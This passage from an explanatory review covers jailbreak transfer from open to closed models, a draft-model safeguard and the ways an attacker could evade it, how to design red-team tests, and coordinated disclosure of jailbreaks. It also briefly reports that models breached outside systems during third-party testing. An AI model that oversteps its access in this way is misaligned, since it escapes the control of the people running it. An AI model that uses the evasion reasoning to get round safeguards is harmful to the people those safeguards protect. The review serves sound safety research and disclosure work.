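| Most effective prompts for each request | 73.3% | 84.4% |

Selecting from existing attacks raised the success rate from 53.1% to 81.8%, so a prompt that breaks several open models is a good candidate for breaking others. But the most effective prompts were less useful for ranking models by safety, because they break nearly every model. A developer looking for weaknesses would want the fifth row, while someone comparing products would do better with the last row.

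Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark was biased against models related to the ones used to develop it. They rebuilt it without the Llama models, then without the Gemma model, and tested two related models each time. Success rates on these related models fell by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, and no model moved more than one place in the ranking. When they rebuilt the benchmark without any of its original prompts, the order changed for about four of the 45 pairs of models.

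That is reassuring about the rankings, but the check could have missed some bias. Three of the four relatives had success rates above 90%, which left little room for bias to show. The prompts were also readable text, so the result doesn't carry over to optimised suffixes, which transfer much better between models that share weights.

The fourth relative was a version of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against jailbreaks. The benchmark's prompts succeeded on it only 7% of the time, although the paper reports elsewhere that the success rate exceeded 60% on every held-out model. The hardening may work in general, or only against prompts developed on ordinary models.

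### A small model as an early warning

Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, use transfer to detect attacks. When a prompt arrives, a very small *draft model* answers it 20 times. A separate filter, Llama Guard 2, takes the prompt with each answer and labels the answer safe or unsafe. If at least four of the 20 answers are unsafe (more than 15%), the system refuses the request. Otherwise it passes the prompt to the large model. The user never sees the draft answers, so their quality doesn't matter.

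The system can catch a jailbreak that works on the draft model only some of the time. If each of 20 independent drafts has a 20% chance of being unsafe, the system catches the prompt about 59% of the time. If the chance per draft is 50%, it almost always catches the prompt, but if the chance is 10%, it does so only about 13% of the time. Refusing after a single unsafe draft would catch more attacks but cause more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of drafts for harmless prompts, about 18% of those prompts would have at least one flagged draft.

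The researchers tested draft models with 125 and 135 million parameters against attacks on three models with up to 72 billion. With the smaller draft model, the system missed 32.4% fewer jailbreaks on average than Llama Guard given only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for suffixes from Zou and colleagues' search, but under 8% for AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts. Compared with Llama Guard given the large model's actual answer, the system missed 17.4% fewer on average, though results varied widely between attacks and models.

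The false-alarm rate was about 2%, the same as for Llama Guard alone. The harmless prompts were ordinary writing, reasoning and general-knowledge tasks, so the rate could be higher for legitimate questions about topics such as poisons or computer security. In an appendix, accuracy on harmless prompts reaches 95% at a threshold of 20%, which means a false-alarm rate of 5%. The stricter 15% threshold should cause at least as many false alarms, which seems inconsistent with the 2% rate. Even 2% is far above the 0.05% of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's newer classifiers refused, though the two tests used different prompts.

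The draft model rejected an attack in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. Waiting for the large model's full answer and then checking it took up to 8.8 seconds with one model and more than 334 with another. This comparison favours the draft model, because the researchers ran everything on a single graphics processor and the output filter waited for the complete answer, which Anthropic's output classifier doesn't do. The saving also applies only to blocked requests, since every harmless prompt still goes to the large model.

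The safeguard depends on attacks transferring from large models to small ones, which they do unevenly. Suffixes transferred to the two chosen draft models up to 88% of the time, but far less often to two newer models of similar size. AutoDAN's prompts mostly transferred less than 20% of the time. A small model may also be unable to decode a cipher or follow a complicated scenario, so its drafts would look harmless even though the large model would comply.

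Some of the warning may come from the harmful request itself rather than from a shared weakness. OPT-125M, one of the draft models, has no safety training, so it may write something harmful even without a jailbreak, because it has no refusal to overcome. One could test this by comparing its answers to jailbreaks with its answers to the same requests in plain words.

An attacker who knows about the safeguard could look for prompts that break the large model but leave the draft model's answers harmless. Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the two models split text into different tokens, but they didn't test it. The obstacle applies mainly to searches that swap tokens, whereas AutoDAN rewrites whole passages, which any model can process.

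### What a transfer test can and cannot show

A transfer test takes attacks developed on other models and tries them on the target. If an attack gets a harmful answer that the plain request doesn't, the target has a weakness, regardless of where the attack came from. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses this reasoning to justify testing defences with publicly circulating jailbreaks. A defence that fails against those already has a problem, regardless of what a more determined attacker might do.

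If every attack fails, the target may be robust, or the testers may have used the wrong attacks. When 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1% by a standard statistical rule, but only for attacks like those tested. That estimate doesn't cover an attacker who studies the target and revises the prompt after each refusal.

Attacks often fail to transfer even between systems that are all vulnerable. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes a public competition against 50 AI agents in which people caused about 60,000 policy violations, roughly one in every 25 chats. Only 15% to 50% of the attacks also worked on other models. Someone who tested one agent with a few attacks that had worked on another could easily have concluded that it was safe.

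*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests the same defences against fixed attacks, written in advance, and adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revised the hidden instructions after seeing how the defended agent responded. Several defences that had stopped most of the fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used only 40 cases for each model, chosen because the model was vulnerable in them, so 50% is not a typical rate. Not all of the fixed attacks came from open surrogates, but they share the main limitation of a transfer test because they were not tailored to the defence.

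Adaptive attacks require a lot of resources, so *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes testing defences in stages. Testers begin with standard attacks and try stronger ones only if the defence blocks the earlier ones. A transfer test would be a sensible first stage.

Even a strong direct test can miss a working attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, reports a test of four closed systems under identical conditions. Testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but not those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wrote that a universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

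### What a sound test would specify

To measure the danger from open models, testers need attacks developed on several surrogates. The surrogates should come from different model families and include at least one that resists attack well and, if possible, one related to the target. Testers should put the same search effort into each surrogate, and should also try prompts that failed on the surrogate, since some of those work on the target.

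Red-teamers need to run each prompt many times. If a prompt gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, ten attempts have a 1% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000. In the Gray Swan *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, a chemical-weapons jailbreak has a 1.4% chance of working on GPT-6.2 Astra in a single attempt, which understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

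The judge has to check responses for harmful content, because counting every non-refusal as a success can greatly exaggerate transfer. Testers should also send the same requests without a jailbreak and subtract the rate of harmful responses from the rate with the jailbreak. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that makes a comparison of this kind, reporting the difference between a system's safety under normal conditions and under attack.

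Testing the model and the full system separately shows which of them stopped an attack. Only the developer can switch off the external filters, but outsiders can sometimes tell a filter's block from the model's own refusal. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a safety index on 1 December, reports the two separately. The distinction matters because much of the recent progress comes from filters. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, credits the largest gains in robustness to targeted work such as separate classifiers and extra training, rather than to more capable models.

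A transfer test is most informative next to a direct, adaptive attack on the same system.

| Transferred attacks | Direct attacks | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed | Succeed | The system has weaknesses, and open models help to find them |
| Fail | Succeed | The system has weaknesses that these surrogates don't reveal |
| Succeed | Fail | The direct search was too weak |
| Fail | Fail | The system withstood this much effort |

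Any of these results can change when a developer releases a new closed model or when someone publishes an open model that could serve as a better surrogate, so testers should repeat the test after either event. They should rerun old attacks to check whether earlier fixes still hold, and try new ones to find out what an attacker could do now. Gray Swan, which collects attacks through public competitions, keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

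### Reporting a flaw that many developers share

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models has to report it to all five. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models could plausibly have the same flaw. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields and require different information, so a researcher has to write a new report for each recipient.

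Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had emailed xAI, SpaceXAI's predecessor, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

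Confidentiality agreements can also stop researchers from warning other developers about a jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic require them for reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it isn't clear that a researcher who signs one may tell a second company about the same jailbreak. The risk that attackers will use a published jailbreak before anyone fixes it justifies delaying publication, but not keeping other affected developers uninformed. Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks requires no such agreement and explicitly lets researchers report a finding to other companies.

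Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to send one report to many recipients. The researcher fills in a form with six required fields and chooses which developers, security agencies and incident databases should receive it, and the software sends each a machine-readable version. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design. The tool is new and voluntary, and nobody has yet measured whether it leads to faster fixes.

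Companies also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025, and the forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks. In testimony to the US Congress, Meserole (2026), the forum's director, listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. The list does not include the Chinese developers of the leading open models. The forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

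The Frontier Model Forum defines mandatory incident reports as those a company sends to a public authority after something has happened, so a jailbreak that a researcher has found but nobody has misused may never trigger one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would notify every affected developer at once, give them all the same limited time to fix the problem, and then let the researcher publish. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988.

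A shared deadline would also prevent staggered announcements. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July 2026 that their models had breached outside systems during its tests. The companies disclosed this separately, with Google last, in September. These were testing accidents, not jailbreaks, but they show that companies with the same problem can inform the public at different times.

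Developers also need a common way to decide which reports are urgent. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyberattack jailbreaks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar rating system in November. None of Anthropic's four scores counts how many companies' models a jailbreak works on, although one that works on ten products takes more coordination to fix than one that works on a single product.

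Open models complicate any disclosure deadline because their developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. A researcher who had to wait until every affected model was safe could never publish. Unrepaired copies add little risk of direct misuse, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusals anyway. They matter more for businesses that run AI agents on open models, because a published prompt injection would still work on those agents until each business updated its copy or added a filter.
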